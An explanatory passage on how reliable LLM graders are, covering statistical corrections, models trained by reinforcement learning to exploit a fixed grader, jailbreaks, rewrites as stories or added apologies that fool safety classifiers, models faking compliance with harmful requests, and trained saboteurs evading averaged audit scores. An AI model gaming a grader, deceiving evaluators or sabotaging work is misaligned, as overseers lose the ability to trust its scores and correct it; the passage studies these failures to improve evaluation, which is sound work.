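The false-alarm rate matters most when bad responses are rare. If only 1% of responses are bad, the same grader flags 5.85% of all responses, and about 85% of those flags are false alarms. Using a catch rate of 0.6 instead of the correct 0.9 would give an estimate of 1.5% bad responses. Using the correct catch rate but a false-alarm rate of 4% instead of 5% would give 2.2%, more than double the true figure. With a false-alarm rate of 6%, the estimate would be below zero.

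#### What the interval covers

The two error rates are themselves estimates from a limited number of labelled responses. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* allows for this with a confidence interval based on the variance

[o(1 − o)/n + b²c(1 − c)/m₁ + (1 − b)²f(1 − f)/m₂] / (c − f)²

where o is the observed share, n the number of responses graded, and m₁ and m₂ the numbers of bad and good responses with human labels. The published interval also includes small adjustments that make it more reliable in small samples. Dividing by J² makes the interval very wide for a poor grader.

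With 1,000 graded responses and labels for 100 good and 100 bad responses, the interval in the example runs from about 14% to 25%. If the 100 bad responses come from the hard set, it runs from about 21% to 40% and excludes the true value of 20%. The interval accounts for the small number of labels, but not for labelled errors being unrepresentative. More labels from the hard set would narrow the interval without correcting the estimate.

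The paper shows that the correction remains valid when the share of bad responses differs between the labelled set and the responses in use. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) tested this by changing the balance of good and bad responses in the labelled set. The correction was robust, although another method made better use of the same number of labels. Developers can therefore label as many bad responses as they need without matching their natural frequency. But the correction is valid only if the grader's error rates on good and bad responses stay the same. The paper acknowledges that differences in length, style or type of prompt can change these rates, and choosing errors for their difficulty almost certainly will.

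#### Labelling a random sample instead

The correction sometimes isn't worth the labeling it requires. If 20% of responses are bad, a developer has to label about 500 random responses to find 100 bad ones. Those 500 labels are enough to estimate the bad share directly, to within about 3.5 percentage points. In tests on human votes between chatbots, *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* found that, for all seven graders, the corrected estimate was no more precise than a direct estimate from the same number of human labels. On an easier task, a small OpenAI model was accurate enough for the corrected estimate to be more precise.

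The correction is most useful when the developer can reuse the labels for many evaluations, or can easily get labelled errors by planting them. But reusing labels and planting errors both make the catch rate more likely to be wrong.

Another option, prediction-powered inference, combines a random labelled sample with the grader's verdicts on everything else. Suppose the grader flags 22% of all responses. On the labelled sample, it flags 23%, while experts find that 20.5% are bad. The grader's figure was 2.5 points too high on the sample, so the estimate for all responses is 22% minus 2.5 points, or 19.5%. This method doesn't need a separate catch rate, but the sample has to resemble the responses in use. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) compares it with the correction above and finds that prediction-powered inference has the greatest advantage when the grader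 is close to guessing.

Random samples can mislead too, because a few wrong labels can greatly distort the results when errors are rare. Chavoshi, Trivedi and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of Label Noise from Large Language Models Generated Annotations*, simulated a test in which 10% of cases were positive and 10% of the negative cases were wrongly labelled positive. A perfect detector appeared to catch only 53% of the cases labelled positive.

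### Comparing two systems with one grader

Many evaluations are only meant to show which of two systems is better. If the grader has the same error rates on both, the measured difference in their rates of bad responses is J times the true difference. With the grader above, systems with 20% and 10% bad responses would appear to have 22% and 13.5%. The difference shrinks from 10 points to 8.5, but the same system still scores better.

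If the grader's error rates differ between two systems, the comparison can come out backwards. Suppose 22% of a second system's responses are bad, but they are more convincing and the grader catches only 75% of them. The grader then flags 20.4% of this system's responses and 22% of the first system's, so the worse system looks better. This could easily happen, since newer agents' failures seem to be harder to catch.

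Crayton (2026), in *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, gives the general rule. The grader's net error on a system is its false alarms minus its misses, as a share of all responses:

f(1 − b) − (1 − c)b

When a grader scores two systems, the measured difference between them is off by the difference between the grader's net errors on each system. The grader's average accuracy over both systems doesn't show whether those net errors are equal.

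Crayton tested this on comparisons between prompts. Six models answered 180 questions about cities, films and scientists that don't exist. Some follow-up prompts were neutral requests to reconsider, while others put pressure on the model, for instance by insisting that the film was real. A grader that combined fixed rules with a language model marked unsupported claims. On a balanced sample of 288 responses, the grader had an F1 of 0.916, which most researchers would probably consider good. But its false-alarm rate ranged from 2.6% under one prompt to 33.3% under another.

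With so few responses per prompt, that range could be due to chance. Crayton's comparison of identical cases is stronger evidence. It compared a prompt expressing confidence in the model's knowledge with a neutral prompt on 300 matched pairs of a model and a question. The confident prompt raised unsupported claims by 9.3 points according to the grader, but by 2.3 points according to the reference labels, and the smaller increase is compatible with no effect. The grader overstated the increase by 7.0 points, with an interval from 1.3 to 12.8. In two other comparisons, the grader and the reference labels agreed on the direction of the difference.

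The reference labels came from another language model, not from people, so the study shows only that two automatic methods disagree, though the errors are presumably the grader's. Crayton also tried to correct one comparison using a separate error rate for each prompt, but with 48 labelled responses per prompt, the interval ran from −14.6 to +19.7 points.

The study also includes a hard sample, which overrepresents difficult responses. After a prompt that appealed to authority, 63% of the grader's flags in the hard sample matched the reference labels, compared with 97% in the balanced one. Either figure would mislead a reader who applied it to the other sample.

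#### A correction that made the comparison worse

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, examined saving labels by measuring a grader's error rates once and using them to correct the scores of several models. Two graders marked answers by Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to biology questions with a known answer key. Gemma's true accuracy was 4.8 points higher than Qwen's.

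| | Mistral Large as grader | Gemma 4 31B as grader |
|---|---|---|
| Youden's J on Gemma 3's answers | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| Youden's J on Qwen's answers | 0.38 | 0.53 |
| Gemma's lead, uncorrected | −12.7 points | −11.5 points |
| Gemma's lead, with shared error rates | −33.0 points | −21.8 points |
| Gemma's lead, by prediction-powered inference | +14.9 points | +13.7 points |

Both graders were much worse at judging Gemma's answers than Qwen's. The uncorrected scores already favoured the wrong model, and the shared correction widened the gap because it divides by J. Its intervals also excluded zero, so a reader would have been confident in the wrong conclusion. Measuring error rates separately for each model removed that false confidence, but with Mistral Large the interval ran from −63.5 to +52.8 points, too wide to show which model was better. Prediction-powered inference, with labels for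 each model, identified the better model but greatly overstated its lead.

These models are small, the graders are weak, and biology was chosen as the bad case. In mathematics, J was between 0.40 and 0.67 and the models were almost tied, yet the shared correction still gave Qwen a lead of 5.7 to 8.9 points. Fiedler recommends reporting J for each system, along with the difference and its interval. That requires some labelled responses from every system, which removes much of the saving in labelling.

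### When responses are chosen or trained to please the grader

Developers often use a grader to choose which responses to keep. Suppose the grader from the earlier example screens 1,000 responses, 200 of them bad, and the developer keeps only those it accepts. That leaves 760 good responses and 20 bad ones, so the bad share falls from 20% to 2.6%. If the same grader then checks the remaining responses and gives the same verdicts, it will catch none of the 20 bad ones, because the developer has selected the errors that this grader misses, as in the example of A and B.

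A grader can overstate success by more when it chooses the best of many attempts, because a model that can't solve a problem may still produce an attempt that looks right. Zhou had the small model Qwen3-1.7B write 16 programs for each of 120 coding problems and then grade them itself. With one program per problem, the share of programs the grader passed was 20 percentage points higher than the share that worked. When the grader chose among all 16, the gap was 58.8 points, while the share of chosen programs that worked barely changed, from 27% to 29%.

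#### Training against a fixed grader

Training goes further than selection because it changes what the model writes. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) used reinforcement learning to train two small models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, on school mathematics problems. The reward came from a fixed grader that saw the solution but not the correct answer. Wang set each grader's cut-off so that it accepted 80% of correct solutions at the start. The table shows some of the results for the smaller model, which solved 33% of a separate set of problems before training.

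| Grader | Wrong answers caught at the start | Wrong answers caught after 100–150 steps | Model's accuracy after 150 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 55% | 1% | 9% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 74% | 14% | 25% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 73% | 11% | 21% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 72% | 24% | 30% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 84% | 53% | 33% |

Every grader caught far fewer errors by the end of training, although none of them had changed. A test set collected before training would have given the same catch rate throughout. In terms of the formula for c, training had moved the model's errors towards kinds that the graders rarely catch, often fluent solutions with one slip. In one that Qwen2.5-7B accepted, the larger model correctly worked out that three people drew 5, 8 and 28 pictures, but gave the total as 31 instead of 41.

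The correction formula fails here too. If 75% of the trained model's answers are wrong, and Qwen2.5-3B catches 14% of them with a false-alarm rate of 20%, it flags 15.5% of all answers. With the old catch rate of 74%, the formula puts the share of wrong answers at about −8%, which a developer would round up to zero.

Wang found no clear gain in accuracy with any of the graders. For the larger model, the graders seem to be the cause, because rewarding correct answers directly raised its accuracy by 5.4 points. The smaller model showed no detectable gain even with that direct reward, so the training method may have been too weak for it.

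Graders that separated right from wrong answers better at the start tended to lose less of their catch rate during training, with a rank correlation of −0.69 between initial quality and how far they were eventually fooled. But the three graders in the middle of the table started within two points of one another and ended up 13 points apart, so a score on a fixed set only roughly predicts how much the catch rate will fall. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) reports that language models grading mathematics were more accurate than rule-based checkers on fixed tests but easier to exploit during training. Wang's graders were small and gave their verdicts without reasoning, and stronger ones may hold up better.

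Optimisation can have this effect without changing a model's weights. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes an automated loop for improving an agent. The loop raised the agent's score from 23.1% to 80.0%, mainly by imitating wording that the grader favoured. The researchers also tuned a grader on ten labelled cases, and it came to fit those cases better than it fit human judgement in general.

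#### Whether a second grader would notice

A grader that played no part in training may also fail to detect the problem. Zhou trained Qwen3-4B on school mathematics problems, using the model's own verdicts on its answers. Its pass rate rose from 72% to 94%, while its true accuracy stayed at about 20%. Models from other companies also accepted more of the wrong answers after training. Gemma-3-12B's rate rose from 76% to 92%, and Llama-3.1-8B's rose from 48% to 57%. A panel that accepted an answer only if all three models accepted it still passed 55% of the wrong ones, up from 44%.

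Using the panel's verdict as the reward made things worse. The trained model learned to write answers that all three graders accepted, and Qwen3-14B, which had supplied none of the reward, went from accepting 56% of the wrong answers to 85%. A separate grader is therefore a weak check if it judges answers much like the one used in training.

Zhou deliberately kept accuracy low by preventing the model from reasoning before it answered. When the model could reason, the gap between its pass rate and its accuracy was only about 9 to 13 points. The inflation also varied by chance, since two of five training runs with a Gemma model showed none.

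Changing how the grader worked helped much more than adding graders. When Qwen3-4B had to write down its own answer before judging the one it was shown, it accepted 1.2% of the wrong answers, compared with 71.9% when the prompt just told it to recompute the solution. But the grader must be able to solve the problem, and the answer must be one it can compare with its own. On the coding problems, the same instruction made the weakest grader slightly worse.

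For tasks without such answers, the developer has to keep measuring the grader on current outputs. After each round of training or change to the selection rule, the developer has to draw a random sample and have experts or tests that were not used to produce the reward decide which responses are bad.

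## Graders in safety evaluations

Whether a response is harmful depends mostly on what it would help someone do, and an answer key or program can rarely settle this. A grader may therefore judge the response by how it sounds. Two kinds of hard case test for this: useless or harmless text that sounds harmful, and harmful text in a mild or helpful tone.

Suppose someone asks a model how to get into a neighbour's bank account. One response is full of criminal slang and boasting but contains nothing usable. A grader that judges by tone will flag it, which is a false alarm. The same grader may miss a response that explains a working method in a friendly, helpful tone and ends with a reminder about privacy.

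A grader's false alarms and misses move safety scores in opposite directions. Researchers often test a model's safeguards with jailbreaks, prompts meant to get round its safety training, and report the attack success rate, usually the share of harmful requests for which the attack produces at least one response that the grader flags. False alarms raise this rate, so the attack looks stronger and the model less safe than it is. Misses lower the rate and make the model look safer. If a test contains both errors, the average can be about right while the ranking of models or attacks is wrong.

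### Responses that only sound harmful

Early jailbreak studies often counted an attack as successful if the response contained no standard refusal phrase. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, compared this method and eight other graders with human ratings of 1,361 responses. All scores ran from 0 (harmless) to 1 (fully harmful). The table shows four of the graders.

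| Grader | Average score minus human score | Average size of error on responses people rated above 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Search for refusal phrases | +0.48 | 0.37 |
| OpenAI's moderation filter | −0.16 | 0.76 |
| HarmBench classifier | +0.01 | 0.24 |
| StrongREJECT | +0.01 | 0.20 |

The phrase search greatly overstated harm because it gave the maximum harm score to any response that didn't refuse, including incoherent ones. The moderation filter understated harm. It was off by 0.76 on responses that people considered at least partly harmful, so it must have failed to flag most of them.

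The jailbreaks themselves seem to cause many of the useless responses. Souly and colleagues tried 37 jailbreaks on Dolphin, a model with no safety training that answers harmful requests even without a jailbreak. The jailbreaks that were best at preventing refusals in other models tended to make Dolphin's answers worse. They also lowered GPT-4o's scores on ordinary multiple-choice questions. A grader that checks only for refusal will therefore tend to give higher scores to the jailbreaks that most degrade the answers.

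StrongREJECT, the grader that the paper introduces, has a language model decide whether the response refuses and rate how specific and how convincing it is. After rescaling both ratings to run from 0 to 1, it calculates

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

A response that doesn't refuse and gets 0.25 for specificity and 0.75 for being convincing scores 0.5 overall. This scoring method works well against rambling or empty answers, but a fluent, detailed and wrong answer can still score highly.

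#### Models that pretend to comply

Some models deliberately write answers that only appear to comply with harmful requests. *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (Panfilov, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) describes a response in which the open model QwQ-32B gave instructions for making two chemicals that don't exist. The researchers offered more than 80 models a choice between refusing a harmful request, complying and pretending to comply. Many often chose to pretend, while GPT-5 and Kimi-K2 almost never did. Because the prompt suggested pretending and gave an example of it, the test doesn't show how often models do this unprompted. But the paper also cites safety tests by OpenAI and Anthropic in which responses that only appeared to comply caused grading errors.

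To test graders, the researchers instructed models to write harmful-sounding answers with deliberate flaws, and discarded refusals. These answers fooled all eight graders, including StrongREJECT running on GPT-5-mini, and more capable models wrote more convincing fakes. LlamaGuard, an older grader, did best, which the researchers attribute to its general tendency to miss harmful responses.

The researchers trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, to detect dishonesty. They did not try out the instructions to confirm that they were harmless. On mathematics problems with a harmful theme, whose answers are easy to check, a probe separated QwQ-32B's deliberately wrong answers from its right ones with an F1 of 96%. The probes also flagged over 99% of the fake answers that three open models gave to harmful requests, but less than 5% of answers to ordinary requests.

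This is good evidence that the models were trying to deceive, but a model can try to write a flawed recipe and fail, as often happened with the model-written reactions in *FREA*. I expect fewer such failures here, since a recipe that calls for an invented chemical can't work. Still, some of the supposed false alarms may be correct verdicts.

### Harmful content in a mild tone

Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thy Judge*, tested whether a change in style alone can make a grader miss harm. They took 100 responses with human labels, half of them harmful, and had a language model rewrite each one as a bulleted list, a news report and a story. New human labels for the rewrites matched the original labels in 99–100% of cases, so the rewriting rarely changed whether a response was harmful.

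Lists made almost no difference, but stories did. The table gives the results for the four graders.

| Grader | Harmful responses missed: original | As a story | False alarms: original | As a story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 12% | 36% | 22% | 14% |
| ShieldGemma | 50% | 70% | 10% | 4% |
| WildGuard | 2% | 12% | 12% | 6% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 4% | 2% | 12% | 18% |

The HarmBench classifier had the largest increase in misses, 24 percentage points. The three graders that missed more also raised fewer false alarms, so part of the increase came from the story style making them more lenient. Greater leniency explains most of the change for WildGuard, because its Youden's J fell only from 0.86 to 0.82. The HarmBench classifier's J fell from 0.66 to 0.50, so it also became worse at telling harmful responses from harmless ones. The samples are small. WildGuard missed six of 50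 harmful stories, compared with one of the originals.

A shift like this can change a safety score considerably. If 30% of a model's responses are harmful, the HarmBench classifier would flag about 42% of all its responses in the original style and 29% if they were written as stories. A developer might conclude that the model had become much safer when it had only started to write its answers as stories.

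Eiras and colleagues also tested the graders on model outputs altered specifically to mislead them. WildGuard, the most accurate of the four on ordinary responses, missed every harmful response altered this way. A grader's accuracy on ordinary text, even in several styles, is therefore weak evidence of its accuracy under attack.

#### Apologies

Models usually apologise when they refuse a harmful request, so a grader might treat an apology as a sign of safety. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), in *Safer or Luckier?*, had 11 language models compare each response with a copy that began with an apology and a refusal but then gave the same content. The right verdict was a tie. GPT-4 Turbo chose the apologetic copy 97 percentage points more often than the original. Most of the other graders also preferred the apologetic copy, but Command R chose the original 49 points more often, and Command R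 Plus showed almost no preference.

The effect was smaller in a more realistic comparison between two models' responses. Adding the apology to all of one model's responses moved its win rate by up to 15 points, which is still more than enough to reverse the ranking of two similar models. Swapping the order of the two responses moved the win rate by up to 29 points.

Graders' agreement with people, which was between 62% and 71%, did not reliably indicate which graders would resist these influences. This may be because, as Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant explain, if 80% of the safe responses in a labelled set contain an apology, a grader can agree with people simply by looking for apologies. To detect this, a tester has to separate the apology from the safe content, as the edited copies do.

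A panel of three graders, chosen partly for their opposing biases, was much less sensitive than most single graders, though apologies and order still affected it. These models all date from 2024 or earlier, so current graders may behave differently.

### Near-chance accuracy on contested outputs

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) examined safety graders. The researchers put 100 harmful requests to four open models using five methods, which ranged from repeating the request to automated jailbreaks. People then rated 6,642 of the outputs from 1 (explicit refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and the researchers counted ratings of 3 or more as harmful.

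Four purpose-built safety graders did little better than guessing on a subset of 2,746 outputs, half harmful and half harmless. With plain requests, for example, the HarmBench classifier was right on 45% of Llama-3.1-8B's outputs and 58% of Gemma 3 27B's. Changing the cut-off would not have helped much. The grader JailJudge had an AUROC (0.5 is chance) between 0.48 and 0.64 on Llama's outputs, depending on the attack.

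However, people labelled only outputs that another grader, a fine-tuned version of StrongREJECT, had flagged as harmful. Plain refusals, which almost any grader gets right, rarely pass such a filter. The near-chance accuracy therefore applies to contested cases, not to a typical set of outputs.

A grader can be right on 55% of these cases and still be right on most outputs overall. Suppose an attack produces 10,000 outputs and the first grader flags 500, of which 100 are harmful and 400 are harmless. A second grader is right on 55% of each group. For simplicity, assume that the other 9,500 outputs are all harmless and that the second grader is right on 98% of them.

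| Outputs | Number | Second grader is right | Second grader flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the first grader, harmful | 100 | 55 | 55 |
| Flagged by the first grader, harmless | 400 | 220 | 180 |
| Not flagged by the first grader | 9,500 | 9,310 | 190 |
| Total | 10,000 | 9,585 | 425 |

The second grader is right on 96% of all outputs, but only 55 of the 425 outputs it flags are harmful. Counting its flags would suggest that 4.25% of outputs are harmful, when the true figure is 1%.

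#### Why the researchers filtered the outputs

The filter was meant to limit labelling costs. Most jailbreak attempts fail, and one of the attacks, Best-of-N, makes up to 10,000 attempts at each request. Labelling a random sample would have spent the budget on refusals that people and graders agree about. The filter is also a reasonable choice for studying attack success. Only flagged outputs can count as successes, so the relevant measure is precision, the share of flagged outputs that are really harmful.

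The paper counts 1,437 of the 6,642 flagged outputs as harmful, a precision of 22%. It swaps the two percentages in print, but it also reports that the number of outputs falls as the harm rating rises, which fits the counts.

Low grader precision distorts measured attack success rates most when an attack makes many attempts. Suppose a model refuses a request every time, but the grader wrongly flags 2% of the refusals as harmful. If these errors are independent, an attack that makes 100 attempts has an 87% chance of being flagged at least once, and under the usual rule one flag counts as success. In one comparison, Best-of-N, which makes many attempts, had the highest success rate of the attacks before the researchers corrected for precision and the lowest afterwards.

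They also recommend collecting several flagged outputs for each request before declaring success. If errors were independent, ten flagged outputs at a precision of 22% would include at least one harmful output 92% of the time. The errors probably aren't independent, since the graders' accuracy varied widely between requests, so ten flags on the same request could all be the same mistake.

The labels measure a model's willingness to comply, so an output could count as harmful even if its instructions would fail. Flagging a deliberately useless answer might therefore be correct in this study but a false alarm under StrongREJECT's definition. The study's definition suits testing whether the safeguards held, while StrongREJECT's suits estimating how much an attacker gained.

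#### Better results on other collections

*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) found much higher accuracy on two sets of human-labelled responses that had not gone through such a filter. The first has 400 responses, including refusals. The second has 330, all written by GPT-4o mini and none of them refusals, so easy refusals can't raise accuracy on it. StrongREJECT was right on 89.5% of the first set and 93.0% of the second. JADES, the best of the six graders, was right on 92.3% and 95.2%. It splits a harmful request into smaller questions and scores how well the response answers each one.

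All three studies used the HarmBench classifier, so it offers the clearest comparison. It was right on 83% of the original responses in *Know Thy Judge* and 88% of Mu's first set, but it was close to chance on the filtered outputs. The filter probably accounts for much of the difference, though the attacks and the attacked models also differed. Mu's two sets come from projects that proposed JADES and one of the other graders, which could give those graders an advantage, but JADES did best on both.

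Mu's results also show that correcting for precision alone can make an estimate worse. On the second set, JailbreakBench's grader had an accuracy of 85.5% and a precision of 64.7%. Together with its F1, these figures imply that it flagged 85 responses, 55 of them correctly, and missed 18 of the 73 harmful ones. It would therefore give a success rate of 26%, when the true rate was 22%. Multiplying 26% by the precision removes the false alarms but doesn't add back the misses, so the result is 17%, which is further from the true rate than the uncorrected figure. *A Coin Flip for Safety* can't estimate the misses, since nobody labelled the outputs that its filter had passed.

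### JudgeStressTest

*A Coin Flip for Safety* also turns its hardest cases into a test set, JudgeStressTest. The paper starts with equal numbers of harmful and harmless outputs for each attack and model, and keeps the 971 on which at most one of the four graders agreed with the human label.

All four graders will do badly on these cases by construction, so the researchers checked whether the cases would also be hard for a grader that had no part in choosing them:

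1. Set one grader aside.
2. Find the cases on which none, or exactly one, of the other three was right.
3. Measure how often the grader that was set aside is right on them.
4. Repeat with each of the other graders.

Three of the four graders were each right on 51–59% of the full set, but on only 17–30% of the cases that all three other graders got wrong. When exactly one of the other graders was right, accuracy ranged from 34% to 45% across the four graders. Guessing would give about 50%, so the graders clearly share mistakes, and the test is also hard for graders that weren't used to select it.

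Graders can fail on the same cases even when those cases aren't difficult to understand. Graders that all flag nearly everything will fail together on the same harmless outputs. Wrong human labels have a similar effect, because good graders will all disagree with them. The researchers reviewed 90 of the outside workers' labels and agreed with 95%. If 5% of the labels in a balanced set of 2,746 were wrong, about 137 cases would be mislabeled, and if most of them passed the selection, they could make up as much as 14% of the stress test. A new grader's failures on JudgeStressTest are therefore worth reading individually before concluding that the grader is at fault.

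The paper also takes the opposite approach with ReliableBench, which keeps the 41 requests that the graders judged most accurately, with an average accuracy of 70%. Results on these requests should be more trustworthy, but a benchmark chosen this way will leave out some kinds of harm because they are hard to recognise.

### When a model softens the harmful case

Safety training may interfere when a model is asked to write more harmful test cases, as it did with Dev and colleagues' planted violations. When Panfilov and colleagues instructed models to write fake harmful answers, some refused even that or gave only general background, such as the history of explosives. Souly and colleagues added the model Dolphin to their study because the safety-trained models gave too few harmful responses.

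A softened answer might be harder to discard than an outright refusal. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) gives an extreme example. After an experimental kind of safety training, a model that was asked for a bomb-making tutorial explained that "bomb" can mean a delicious dish and gave a recipe for chicken fajitas. A person would spot the substitution immediately, but an automated pipeline might record the answer as a harmful tutorial because the model was asked for one.

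Such a case is a label error, which penalises a good grader and rewards one that reacts to the word "bomb".

Models may soften harmful text less when they only have to rewrite it than when they write it from scratch. In *Know Thy Judge*, the human labels hardly changed after rewriting. None of these studies measured how often models soften harmful cases they write from scratch, so for now the only safe approach is to have people check the cases. Using a model without safety training avoids most refusals, but its errors and style may differ from those of the models the grader will evaluate in use.

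Safety training can also make a grader refuse to process harmful text. To make refusals less likely, Mu used an underlying model without the usual safeguards.

### Graders for deception, sycophancy and sabotage

Safety evaluations increasingly test for misconduct by the model itself, such as deceiving its user, sabotaging a task or telling people what they want to hear (sycophancy). The evidence is often spread over a long transcript, and the model's tone may be pleasant throughout.

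Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) is a tool in which one model simulates users and software to provoke unsafe behaviour in the model being tested, and another grades the transcripts. Anthropic has used it to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. By default, the grader scores 36 qualities, including whether the model deceives the user. Anthropic warns that the scores are mainly useful for comparing models, because they depend on an arbitrary mix of scenarios. It also found slight evidence that some graders favour models from their own family, and advises people using Petri to calibrate the grader on transcripts they have read themselves.

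In *Bloom*, which describes a related tool, Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025) compared the scores of 11 graders with human scores on 40 transcripts. Claude Opus 4.1 had the highest rank correlation with the human scores, at 0.86, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 0.75. Both may have had an advantage because the researchers had refined the instructions by studying these two models' failures. With 40 transcripts, the true correlation for Opus 4.1 could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 0.74 to 0.93.

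Gupta and colleagues also planted misconduct in whole models by giving ten of them hidden instructions to behave in some unwanted way. The grader, which couldn't see the instructions, scored each model with and without them. The scores separated nine of the ten pairs. The exception was self-promotion. When the researchers read those transcripts, they found that the ordinary model promoted itself about as often as the instructed one, so the grader was apparently right and the ordinary model was a poor comparison.

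#### An audit of models trained to sabotage

Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) ran a more demanding test in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*. They trained three versions of Claude to sabotage Anthropic's work, for instance by deleting data, and prepared two benign versions. They then used Petri to produce about 2,100 transcripts, with the settings Anthropic uses before a release. A researcher who didn't know which models were which correctly identified all five within a two-hour limit.

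The automated part of the audit exposed only one of the three saboteurs, even though the grader almost always flagged individual transcripts correctly. The benign versions also misbehaved in minor ways, and when the tool averaged the scores over all the transcripts, two of the saboteurs looked no worse than the benign models. The researcher found those two by reading the transcripts with the highest scores. A grader with a high catch rate on single transcripts can therefore still lead developers to the wrong conclusion about a model if they look only at the model's average score.

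The saboteurs were not trained to hide what they were doing, and some of them stated their intentions outright. Treutlein and colleagues say that subtler sabotage, or a model that recognises when it is being tested, would be harder to catch. Their result is best read as evidence that the audit can catch obvious cases.

#### Agreement with human labels

Researchers outside these companies usually validate such graders by measuring how often they agree with people. *DecepEval* (2026), which tests for deception such as an agent claiming to have downloaded a file that doesn't exist, reports 97% agreement. Most of the disagreements were about information that the agent had left out without saying so. The paper says its graders are more sensitive than people to subtle deception, but the extra flags could equally be false alarms.

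*SWE-DeceptionBench* (2026), a paper on deception in software work, compared three graders with the final human labels on 100 responses. The best grader agreed with the labels on 94% of them. The researchers chose it using those same responses, so the figure may be slightly too high. There isn't much room for improvement, though, because the two people who labelled the responses initially agreed with each other on only 90–92%.

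*Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) guards against this kind of optimism by testing candidate graders on two sets of 30 cases. The researchers used the first set for development, and people labelled the second only after the grader's instructions were final. On each set, a grader had to reach a kappa of at least 0.70, and people could reject no more than 15% of its verdicts that an agent had lied. Only GPT-5.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 passed.

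The choice of cases can also raise or lower these figures. *The Granularity Gap* (2026), a study of sycophancy in Google's Gemini models, had people check 73 responses chosen because the grader's repeated votes varied. These are contested cases, like the outputs in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, and the study treats the results only as a consistency check. *Confidently Deceptive* (2026) instead left out responses that people had labelled unclear, which probably makes its grader look better than it would in use.

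On the remaining responses, that grader caught 88.9% of the deceptive ones and wrongly flagged 11.4% of the others. People agreed with 94.4% of its flags, but the figures imply that about two thirds of the responses were deceptive. If deception were rare, a much smaller share of its flags would be correct at the same error rates.
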